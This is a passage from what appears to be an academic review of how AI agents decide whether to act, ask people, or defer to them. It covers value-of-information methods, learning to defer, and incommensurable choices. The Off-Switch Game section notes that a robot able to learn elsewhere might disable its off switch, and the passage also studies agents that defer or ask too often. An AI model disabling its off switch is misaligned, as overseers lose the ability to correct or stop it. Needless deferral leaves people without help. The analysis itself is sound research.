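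Wang draws this distinction when he compares his proposal with robust optimisation, a family of techniques for deciding when the correct weights are uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists, while the ensemble assumes that there is none, even for someone who knows everything relevant. The weights themselves don't show which assumption is true. An agent can search the records and ask the members how they weigh the goals. If the range of weights then shrinks, at least part of it was due to ignorance. If it doesn't, the remaining weights may all be permissible, or the agent may have searched in the wrong place.

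The limits of the range may also be vague. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow that it can be indeterminate whether a weighting is permissible, and hence whether two options are incommensurable. An agent will therefore face some borderline cases of hard choices, however carefully the committee sets the range.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose detecting conflict without a range, by adding up the considerations on each side separately. With equal weights, A's four-point lead in research counts as two points for A, and B's lead in teaching counts as two points against A. A choice between two identical interview rooms has nothing on either side. The net difference is zero in both comparisons, but their model classifies the first as conflict and the second as indifference. They illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either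 someone's mother or 1,000 other people, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

The considerations favouring C total two points and those favouring B total a quarter of a point, which is lopsided enough to make the choice between them easy. The model replaces the range with thresholds for how lopsided is enough, but someone still has to set them, which raises the same question of authority.

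### Separating two kinds of uncertainty in language models

An agent built on a large language model may have no explicit scores or weights to vary. Wang accepts that his argument about optimisation may not apply directly to such models, because they predict text rather than compute a best option. A developer can instead have the model report its own uncertainty.

A single confidence score has limited use because an agent may be unsure for different reasons. If someone asks for a shirt, low confidence could mean that the shop has hundreds of similar shirts or that the person has not mentioned a size. The agent should search carefully in the first case and ask in the second. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies everything relevant,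 0.5 if it leaves open something about which the person probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its next action will bring it closer to finishing the task. The agent rates the request before it chooses an action, and must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more.

Matsnev tested this on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half the requests, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Five language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, tried the tasks with Matsnev's method and with two methods that use a single confidence score. One discards the score after each step, and the other keeps it in the agent's history. Matsnev used F1 to measure how well the agents judged when to ask. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an agent catches most incomplete requests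 and seldom asks about complete ones.

The two-number method had an average F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks, against 0.39 and 0.50 for the single-score methods. On the shopping tasks it averaged 0.46, against 0.18 and 0.21. Results differed widely between models. In shopping, GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 caught about 11% and asked most of its questions about requests that were already complete. The best threshold also varied by model. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on the household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

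Across all models and benchmarks, agents completed slightly fewer tasks when they reported two numbers (27.0%) than when they used the simplest single-score method (28.6%). Matsnev found that in tasks completed only with the simpler method, the agents reporting two numbers had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next. The models were overconfident under every method, so their scores need correction before they can be used as probabilities.

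Matsnev's two numbers separate an unstated wish from a difficult task, but a hard choice is neither. Suppose the committee asks its agent to recommend one of the two finalists and has already supplied everything it knows and wants. The request leaves nothing out, so request uncertainty should be close to 0. Action confidence might be low, but it would also be low if the agent had trouble opening the application files. The prompt has the agent consider whether the person would be satisfied with any valid option or has a specific intent they failed to communicate, but a committee facing a hard choice may have no such intent and still object if the agent simply picks someone. To cover this case, the agent would need to report separately whether the considerations it already has favour one option.

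*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a rule much like Wang's. The agent receives a description of the preferences or objectives that might apply. If at least one action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should act. If each allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If the constraints rule out every action, for example because no flat meets both the budget and the commuting limit, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

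OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of 4,320 tasks. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike but differed in whether the agent needed to intervene, and it got both right in 86% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it could have just acted. Many of these errors seem to depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues spelled out what the answer had to contain in a separate set of pairs, the share with both decisions right rose from 77% to 98%. A strong model can therefore usually check whether a set of possibilities agree. But the prompt supplied the set in these tests, and the committee's agent would have to work out which weightings are permissible.

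When a prompt does not mention that the answer may be undetermined, models often make an assumption that settles it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some pairs, neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item, so the ranking did not settle the question. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They seldom said that they were making an assumption. Letting them write code did not help, because they built the same assumption into the program.

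These bundles need not be incommensurable, since the person may well have a preference that the ranking does not reveal. But the same habit would hide a hard choice. An agent that always favours the finalist with the highest single score, without saying so, has decided how to weigh research against teaching. Adding an answer such as "there is not enough information to decide" made the models report open questions more often, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer on some questions that the ranking did settle.

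### Predicting what people would find hard

A model might also recognise hard choices by predicting how people would respond to them, without weighing anything itself. Wang accepts that this could work in theory but doubts that it would in practice. Records of people's choices rarely show whether they had a preference, were indifferent or picked arbitrarily. Most people do not know the concept of incommensurability, so they could not label examples reliably, and a small group of experts who know it would not represent everyone else. Wang adds that predicting human reactions is very different from deliberating about the objectives, but this difference matters little if the agent only has to notice that a choice is hard and the committee deliberates.

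His doubts about labels are partly justified. People do show when a choice troubles them. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two decisions. But these signs do not show why a person hesitates, and the reason may be a lack of information. Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving people all the relevant facts and then running the small-improvement test, which they can take without knowing the word "incommensurable".

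Existing tests of language models mostly measure disagreement between people, which is more convenient. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) collects questions that have two valid answers and are likely to divide annotators, such as whether someone is in the wrong for not liking a Valentine's gift, from ten datasets. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of a hard choice. If three committee members firmly prefer the researcher and two firmly prefer the teacher, the committee is divided although no member finds the choice hard. All five might also find the choice hard but choose the researcher because that is what the department usually does.

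The models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) predicted disagreement worst where people were most divided. The study compared the share of people who gave each verdict on a moral dilemma with the share of model responses that gave the same verdict. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split. In those cases the models often gave the same verdict repeatedly, usually "acceptable". A council of several language models did slightly better, with gaps of 0.22 overall and about 0.3 on the most divisive dilemmas. The council resembles Wang's ensemble, but its members differ in how developers trained them, and those differences need not correspond to different permissible ways of weighing the values involved.

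A model could match the majority of human annotators on every ethical judgement and still be unable to tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one, so high agreement can hide this weakness. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority on about 88% to 89% of ethical judgements.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gives more encouraging results. Three people and the models answered the same questions by choosing one of two opposing answers or "uncertain". The less the people agreed, the more often the models chose "uncertain". For most models, the most common disagreement with a person was that the person took a side and the model chose "uncertain". An agent with this tendency would recognise more contested questions than one that always gives a verdict, but it would also consult people about matters they find easy. Offering "uncertain" as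 an explicit option may have contributed to the result, as it did in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,440 questions that set values such as security and independence against each other. The models' priorities in these conflicts differed from those they expressed when rating values in the abstract. For example, concern for people close to oneself gained importance in all ten models, while concern for everyone's welfare lost importance in eight. A developer who asks a model how much research should count in general may therefore get a weight that the model does not apply when it compares two actual candidates.

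Zhang and colleagues measured which value prevailed rather than whether the choice was hard, but one of their results is relevant to building an ensemble. They had the models answer some questions from the perspective of a person with a stake in the outcome. On a proposal for mass surveillance, a model leaned towards security when it spoke as a security official and towards privacy when it spoke as a civil rights activist. In 93 of the 100 pairings of a model with a value, support for the value was highest in the role that favoured it and lowest in the role that opposed it. A developer could give one model several roles and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign of a hard choice. But if the roles include people who care about only one of the values, the answers will differ on many easy choices too. For example, someone who cared only about teaching would choose B over C.

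## Weighing the value of an answer against the cost of a question

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions has to decide whether to ask someone about it. Every question takes someone's time, and an answer helps only if it leads to a better choice. Decision theory has a standard method for weighing the benefit of an answer against the time the question takes, and several research groups have recently built it into language model agents. The method works much better for missing facts and unstated wishes than for hard choices.

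### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz describes LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever a user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

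Each of these responses has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, the expected value of a response is

p × (its value if the user wants an appointment) + (1 − p) × (its value if they don't).

The program should choose the response with the highest expected value. Suppose the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that asking always leads to the right response but places a burden on the user that lowers its value by 0.2. Filling in the appointment is then worth p, the probability that it is the right response. Doing nothing is worth 1 − p, and asking is worth 0.8. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and fill in the appointment when p is higher. If the burden is 0.4, the program should ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the burden is 0.5 or more, it should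 never ask.

Horvitz stresses that the values change with the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold for acting should be lower. Users needed more time with long emails before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. Users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves.

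### What an answer is worth

LookOut's question had two possible answers, and the user's reply settled the matter. The value of information extends the calculation to any question, including one whose answer may be wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for an agent that is unsure what a person wants. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possible wish θ, and U(θ, a) the value of taking action a if θ is the person's wish. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

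V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Let y stand for a possible answer to question q, P(y) for the probability of receiving it, and b_y for the agent's revised probabilities afterwards. The value of the question is how much better the agent expects to do once it has the answer:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

An agent should ask a question q only when its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than the cost of asking it, c. If there are several possible questions, the agent should ask the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and stop when no question's value exceeds its cost.

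Suppose the university committee's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the members want the interviews in person. A correct booking is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If the agent doesn't ask, it should book a room, which is worth 7 on average. If the committee's chair is certain to know what the members want, asking raises the average to 10, so the answer is worth 3.

If the chair is right only 80% of the time, the agent does best to follow the chair's answer, which gives it an 80% chance of a correct booking. That chance is worth 8, compared with 7 for the agent's own guess, so the answer is worth 1. If the chair were right only 70% of the time, the answer would be worth nothing, because the agent's own guess is just as likely to be right. The value of an answer therefore depends on how often the person is right as well as on how unsure the agent is.

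Now suppose that the agent can correct a wrong booking afterwards at a cost of 1. A wrong guess is then worth 9, and acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9, or 9.7. Even a perfect answer adds only 0.3. (This assumes that someone notices the mistake in time. If the finalists have already bought train tickets, a correction costs more.)

| Case | Expected value without asking | Expected value with the answer | Value of the answer |
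|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is always right | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| The answer is right 80% of the time | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| The answer is always right, and the agent can correct a wrong guess at a cost of 1 | 9.7 | 10 | 0.3 |

If the question costs the chair 0.5, the agent should ask in the first two cases and book the room in the third.

The calculated value of an answer also depends on the measure used. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, decision analysts usually use the expected gain in money when the chooser is neutral about risk. When the chooser cares about risk, some analysts use the expected gain in utility, and others use the highest price the chooser should pay for the information.

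Leaving aside the cost of asking, information never has negative value for an agent that uses it correctly, since the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, assuming that the agent revises its probabilities correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer. An answer is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the person replies. For example, if the only free room is available only in the morning, an agent scheduling a committee meeting has no reason to ask whether the committee would prefer the afternoon.

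### When the question is whether to act at all

An agent may also have a single action in mind and be unsure whether to take it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person, to find out when the robot would have reason to leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary approval prompt, such as a request for permission to email the unsuccessful candidates.

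Suppose sending the emails now has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, because the committee may still want to keep some of the candidates in reserve. Sending them without asking is worth 2 on average, and not sending them is worth 0. A perfect judge would approve the emails only when sending them is good, which is worth 6 on average. Asking such a judge therefore adds 4 compared with sending the emails without asking.

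If the judge gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At an error rate of 20%, asking is worth 4. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as sending the emails without asking, and above 40% the agent does better not to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is best only if the person never errs. As an example of a poor judge, they give a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

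They also allow for people who make more mistakes when little is at stake. When the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ²R − |μ|C.

R measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. C is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on the action, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. Users of Claude Code approve almost all of its prompts. They may be judging the actions well if nearly all of them deserve approval. But if they approve without reading, R is close to zero and the prompts achieve little.

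More uncertainty about what a person wants makes a robot more willing to wait. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is too inefficient to help. Too little uncertainty is dangerous, however. In the model of *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the person sometimes errs, a robot has no reason to leave its off switch working unless it is uncertain what the person wants.

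The original game is also limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that could learn about the action's value elsewhere might have reason to disable the switch, look for that information and then decide for itself.

### How language-model agents estimate the value

The examples so far supply the probabilities and values, but an agent that receives a request in ordinary language has to estimate them. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the person might want and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts how a person with each wish would reply and updates the probabilities for each possible reply. The agent then uses the formula to decide whether to ask the best question or act.

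The researchers tested this on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals a person had in mind, diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient had, predict which of three flights a traveller would choose given five earlier choices, and shop online from requests with details removed by the researchers. A correct diagnosis was worth 10, while a correct animal guess was worth 1. They compared the method with four simpler ones: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's confidence reached a set threshold.

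An agent using the formula can stop earlier or later than one that waits for a fixed level of confidence. With a cost of 0.05 per question, the agent in the animal game stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions and produced the same guess. In the medical game, the agent was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions. It kept asking because so much was at stake, and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after 13.

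Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the baselines for each condition. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for example, the method scored 14.14 on the animal and medical games combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold and 14.40 for allowing the maximum number of questions.

The method did worse when each question had a higher cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best baseline by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 but trailed it by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Under the formula, an agent asks only if it expects to gain, so a negative score suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers. This could be due to errors in the model's probabilities, which the researchers found less accurate for diseases than for animals.

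*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a small model to ask good questions. The model watches another agent handle customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline, and can ask a simulated customer a question after each step. The researchers know the customer's true goal during training, and reward the model according to how much the answer raises the probability it assigns to that goal. Asking nothing earns 0, and an unhelpful question earns less. The simulated customer reveals information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

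The researchers trained the model on shop tasks and tested it with five different agents. On average, the agents completed 23.6% of tasks without questions and 27.3% with the trained model's help. With an untrained model several times larger, which asked more than twice as many questions, they averaged 23.0%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also shows that missing information accounted for little of the difficulty. One agent completed 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with them, but only 18% when it had the customer's full instructions from the start.

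As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent. An ideal reasoner could ignore an irrelevant answer, as the proof assumes, but a language model has to read it along with everything else, so a question can worsen its performance even if answering takes the person no effort.

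Information gain and the value of information can also favour different questions. Suppose the committee's agent considers eight members equally likely to be the committee's choice to chair the interviews. Asking who should chair would yield three bits of information, while asking whether the interviews should be in person would yield at most 0.88 bits. But if the agent's only task is to book a room or a video call, only the question about meeting in person can change its booking.

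Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's only reward is becoming more certain. They compared the two in experiments with a method called REVOIR. Like Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR has a language model list what the user might mean, simulate the replies to several questions and estimate how much each would improve the result. It also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts.

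The first test of REVOIR used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. With GPT-5.4-mini, two variants of the method gave answers about as good as REVOIR's when the agent's first answer was final. One variant maximised information gain, and the other asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Both asked more questions than REVOIR, between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many.

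In another version of the test, users could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR behaved much as recommended in the booking example. With a small Llama model and a generous limit on message length, it asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The information-gain version hardly changed, asking 8.2 questions when its answer was final and 7.8 when users could correct it. Under the tightest length limit, however, REVOIR's questions and corrections together came to 2.2, slightly more than the 1.9 questions it asked when its answer was final.

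The second test involved cooking for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with about 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions in this task. It also asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

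Simulated users supplied the answers in these experiments, and real people may respond differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people review some of the conversations in which users could make corrections. The reviewers agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might correct the agent less often. The researchers also tested a simulated user who gave dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", in a fifth of the exchanges, and REVOIR kept its advantage when its answer was final.

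### Why more reasoning did not produce more questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which the model decides for itself when to ask. They let GPT-5.4-mini reason freely before each step and choose whether to ask or answer, at five levels of reasoning effort. At every level above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models use the additional reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. All three models are small and inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

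With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than with any of the methods that asked questions. The researchers found that its answers often covered every interpretation. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so covering every interpretation did not lower its score. A person might not mind reading one such list, but an agent that has to book one kind of interview cannot cover every interpretation.

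### How people decide whether to ask

People sometimes avoid asking a question in the same way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either almost certain to want one kind or equally likely to want either. Participants could list every drink, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

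When there were eight drinks, people asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink. They seem to have weighed asking a question against the effort of answering without one.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to an instruction, such as a friend's request for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Adding a second cabinet, or a similar uncertainty elsewhere, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Greater uncertainty had no further effect on asking, but people became steadily less willing to act as uncertainty grew. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking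 rose by only about 4 points and the rating for acting fell by only about 7.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the first experiment with the value of perfect information, which they call expected regret. In their model, the probability that a person asks is

1 / (1 + exp(−τ(r − c))),

where r is the expected regret of the best available answer, c is the level of regret at which the person is equally likely to ask or not, and τ sets how sharply behaviour changes around that level. With the average values they estimated from the data, people ask about 62% of the time when they are unsure and have eight drinks to list, and about 44% of the time when they have only four. An agent that followed the formula strictly would always ask above the threshold and never below it. People are much less consistent, and ask fairly often even when the answer would gain them little.

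The researchers did not vary the downsides of asking, so their experiments do not show how people weigh them. They point out that a question can cause delay or make someone look incompetent to a superior. They also see "no obvious common currency" for comparing a tedious answer with a broken door. An agent faces the same problem. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question, and REVOIR penalizes words beyond a limit that the user sets. Neither penalty would reflect that the chair has already answered ten questions from other agents that morning.

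Both methods also judge each question by its immediate effect. If the agent needs two answers before it can improve its choice, each question alone may appear worthless, so the agent will ask neither.

### When there is no answer to reveal

All these methods treat the answer as something that exists before the agent asks. Dong and colleagues model it as a hidden state that represents the user's true goals and preferences, and REVOIR models a conversation as starting from an intent the user already has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people act at least roughly in line with a utility function, even if they cannot write it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* states the premises of this approach: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it does not know at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate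 source of information about them. These premises leave out the possibility that the person has not yet formed the preference the agent asks about.

Hadfield-Menell's later work relaxes part of this assumption. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025) describes a method called GOOD, in which an agent lists the goals a user might have, ranks them by probability and asks questions until it is sure enough to act. In the team's experiments, people rarely arrived with a complete plan, and many changed their goals once they learned what the agent could do. GOOD tracks these changes, but an agent that does so can still go wrong if it assumes the user has a definite goal at every moment.

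Suppose the agent thinks the committee is equally likely to prefer either finalist, the researcher or the teacher, and counts a right recommendation as 10 and a wrong one as 0. By the formula, a perfect answer is worth 5, more than the answer about the interviews. But if the members have no settled preference, the assumption fails and the agent cannot gain this 5 by asking. One of them may still click on a name, and the agent would then treat the recommendation as certainly right and record a success, although the click revealed nothing about what the committee wanted.

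The calculation fails in the same way if the agent uses a range of weights. In Wang's ensemble, one finalist won by 7.4 to 6.6 when research had a weight of 0.4, and the other won by the same scores when it had a weight of 0.6. If one of these weights is correct and the agent considers them equally likely, learning which is worth 0.4, because the agent can then expect a score of 7.4 instead of the average, 7. But if both weights are permissible, there is no correct weight to learn.

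The agent may still have reason to ask the committee even if it would learn nothing from the answer. On Chang's view, the answer matters because the members commit themselves by giving it. Someone who rejects that view may still think that the appointment is the committee's to make. The formula values an answer only for the information it provides, so it leaves out both reasons. An agent that followed the formula alone and knew the members had no preference would recommend either finalist without asking.

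A developer could improve the agent by adding "the committee has not decided" to the possibilities it considers and to the answers it offers. Similarly, the model in the flight task can give some probability to the traveller having no preference about a feature such as the number of stops. That possibility lets the agent ignore the feature, but if the committee has not decided between the finalists, the agent should hand the decision to the committee instead of making a recommendation.

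Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the committee is undecided. To decide whether to ask, it needs a value for recommending someone before the members have made up their minds. The agent will ask far more often if the developer sets this value at 0, on the grounds that the agent would be taking over a decision that isn't its own, than if the developer sets it at 10, on the grounds that neither finalist would be a mistake. The agent can't learn which value is right by asking the committee about the finalists, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much it matters that people make such choices themselves.

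## Handing decisions to people whose time is limited

When a person has time to answer only a few of an agent's questions, the agent should ask the ones where their answer would help most. Suppose the university post requires a doctorate or an equivalent qualification, and several applicants hold degrees from abroad. The committee's agent has to judge whether each degree is equivalent. The personnel office could do this instead, but it has time to check only some of them. Unlike the choice between the finalists, each of these judgements has a correct answer. In computer science, "learning to defer" means training a system to decide which cases to keep and which to hand to a person.

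### From low confidence to comparison

An early solution was for the machine to hand over the cases it is least confident about. C. K. Chow worked out the best version of this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule as rejecting a case, and so leaving it to someone else, when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of c, the machine should classify only when it is at least 1 − c sure. With c at 0.3, the agent would judge every degree it was at least 70% sure about and send the rest to the personnel office.

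Chow's rule ignores who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, a model that is unsure about some group of defendants should not hand their cases to a judge who is prejudiced against that group. Madras and colleagues prove that their approach gives the same result as the rejection approach if the person's expected loss is the same in every case, for instance because the person never errs.

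Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss for the machine and the person together. Let x be a case, y the correct answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. The loss is

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first part counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the cases they receive. The average loss is lowest if the system hands over a case whenever

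P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x),

which means that the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. If consulting the person has a cost, the system subtracts it from the left-hand side.

The two rules can pick different cases. Suppose three degrees are in doubt:

| Degree | Chance the agent is right | Chance the office is right | Gain from handing it over |
|---|---|---|---|
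| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

If the agent judges all three degrees itself, it can expect 1.85 correct answers. If the office has time for one, an agent that sends the case it is least confident about will send degree 3, which lowers the expected number correct by 0.10. An agent that compares its own chance of being right with the office's will send degree 2, which raises the number by 0.15. If the office had time for two, this agent would also send degree 1, even though it is most confident about that one. It would keep degree 3 however much time the office had.

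Low confidence can still be a good enough guide to which cases a system should hand over. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies systems in which one model passes cases to another, and proves that confidence alone gives the best result if the second model is equally reliable on every case. Relying on confidence alone can fail when the second model is a specialist. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) similarly argues that a system should hand experts the cases that are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

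A developer could train a classifier, separately estimate how often the person is right, and hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can waste the person's strengths. In their example, the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate answers with a straight line. Trained by itself, the classifier has to fit one line to both groups, and probably fits neither. A classifier trained together with the handover rule can fit its line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. Their method therefore adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers, and training raises that option's score on every example the person got right.

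### Combining, choosing and tracking experts

Learning to defer lets either the machine or the person decide, so it loses any information that only the other has. In an emergency department, for instance, the machine may have the patient's vital signs while the doctor has heard the patient's account. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The machine has one fact and the person has the other. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better, but a model that has both facts is always right.

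Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second model that takes the person's input along with the data. If the person can help with at most a share β of cases, the system should consult them on those where their input is expected to reduce the loss most. This is the same reasoning used to choose degree 2, except that the gain now comes from combining the machine's information with the person's.

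The researchers tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays with a simulated doctor. When the doctor said only whether the patient was healthy, the method did no better than ordinary learning to defer. When the doctor gave a probability for each of four conditions, the method was up to about 5% more accurate, with the largest gain when the system consulted the doctor on 90% of the images. The method beat both the doctor alone and the machine alone only when it consulted the doctor on at least 95% of the images, which would save the doctor little time. Each probability was the share of several real physicians who had reported that condition, so part of the gain may come from pooling their opinions.

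When several experts are available, the system compares its own chance of being right with that of the expert most likely to be right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues found in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) that the usual training methods distort this comparison. Under one method, an example that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training, so the system concentrates on easy cases. Another method credits only one correct expert per example and lowers the scores of the others, so the system can end up ignoring a specialist it seldom needs but cannot replace.

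Montreuil and colleagues estimate each expert's reliability separately. On an image-recognition test with 8 to 32 simulated experts that largely duplicated one another, their system was right about 92% of the time, compared with 91% for a classifier without experts. An earlier method's accuracy fell from 86% to 78% as the number of experts grew. On a test that used five other models as experts, their system reached 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier without experts. But the classifier inside their system scored 94.1% by itself, which suggests that the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred to the experts.

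Training these systems takes many answers from each expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents algorithms that need far fewer. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a model to infer a person's strengths from a small sample of their past decisions, so it can adapt to new people. As the number of examples per expert grew, starting from 20 on one test, the system's accuracy soon approached that of a system trained on every expert's answers. However, the ten experts were simulated. On the two tests with ten categories, each expert was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two, which made their mistakes easier to predict than real people's.

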